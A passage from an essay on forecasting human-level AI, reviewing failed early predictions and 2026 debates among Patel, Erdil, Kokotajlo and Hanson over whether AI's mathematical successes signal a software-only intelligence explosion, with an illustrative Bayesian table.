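The first of those dates has passed, but that is weak evidence against the forecast, which gave only a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025. The forecast will be much easier to judge in 2035. If we treat the three medians as one person's forecast and draw straight lines between them, ruling out arrival by 2025 moves the 50% date from 2035 to about 2039.

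Some forecasts are old enough to check. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 researchers, mostly British and American, when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022 without human-level AI, so nearly six in ten respondents had predicted it too early.

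I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, relied on a milestone. He argued in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a young Newton's only a little more than that. He guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any human to 1994, give or take ten years.

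Some famous failed predictions are less clear. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, so he may not have meant human-level AI. Muehlhauser concluded that people exaggerate the early hype, and that by the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to be careful.

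These failures don't justify adding a few decades to every current forecast. Early researchers expected both milestones and human-level AI too soon, but since 2022 researchers have mostly expected milestones too late. Someone can also make both kinds of error at once, as the reader with the chess milestone did, by expecting AI to reach a milestone later than it does and overestimating what reaching it will mean.

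### Why the same theorems move people differently

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organization often reach very different conclusions about timing. Language models drafted most of the report under the researchers' direction, and its summary gives no figures to support this observation. The reactions to AI's success in mathematics in 2026 are a good example of this disagreement.

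In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields of mathematics, but he argues that AI research needs this less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of proved conjectures has limited value to them, while AI companies want whatever makes a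 model better. A system that tries thousands of ideas and combines methods from different fields would therefore be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

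The gap between 2030 and 2040 is partly due to the dates being for different events. Full automation includes physical work, while an AI could be an expert in every field before there were enough robots to do that work. But Erdil and Kokotajlo gave odds for the same event, so definitions cannot explain why their odds differ.

Erdil expects AI to keep improving. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any game on Steam would go well beyond what Shane Legg asked for in 2011. Erdil thinks AI could reach such a milestone within about a year, but he still expects full automation to come more than a decade later.

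Erdil traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to one assumption, a "software-only singularity". On this assumption, the feedback loop in AI research would run for a long time even with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified high confidence in this, and put the probability of it happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%.

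An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose the theorems lead two people to raise their estimate of the chance that AI takes over AI research within two years from 20% to 80%. Both give human-level AI by 2030 a 90% chance if AI takes over the research and the software-only loop works, and a 10% chance otherwise. They differ only in how likely they think the loop is to work.

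| Confidence that the loop works | Human-level AI by 2030, before the theorems | After the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 55% |
| 15% | 12% | 20% |

The theorems widened the gap between their forecasts from nine points to 35, though neither person made a mistake. They applied Bayes' rule with different false-alarm rates, because the one who doubts the loop can easily imagine AI proving great theorems while human-level AI is still far away.

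Patel must also assume that faster AI research will improve AI at every kind of work. Today's best models can solve a Millennium problem but can't do the job of a video editor for the podcast. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then became useful elsewhere. GPT-6 is still uneven, but it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. Patel expects automated research to make that much progress in one year.

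Robin Hanson drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he asks whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a large library of particular skills. Among people, talent for mathematics is a good sign that someone can learn other hard jobs. Hanson suspects this is because such people have brains that are better at using skills all humans inherit, and a machine trained mainly on mathematics may lack those skills. He expects that even runaway improvement in mathematics and programming would take decades to spread through the economy.

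Hanson supports this with the labor market, where AI has had little visible effect on most jobs and software engineers' total pay has not risen noticeably. One of his readers replied that large companies set pay and hiring once a year, and that most have not completed a full cycle since AI agents became useful. That seems a fair answer about wages, but it doesn't explain why the models improved so much more at tasks a computer can check than at others, which is the stronger part of Hanson's case.

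METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which bears on Erdil's doubt more directly than any theorem does. Believers in a software-only singularity predict effects like a doubling without faster growth in computing power. But ten years of progress in six months would require a 20-fold speedup, and Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing while METR took its measurements.
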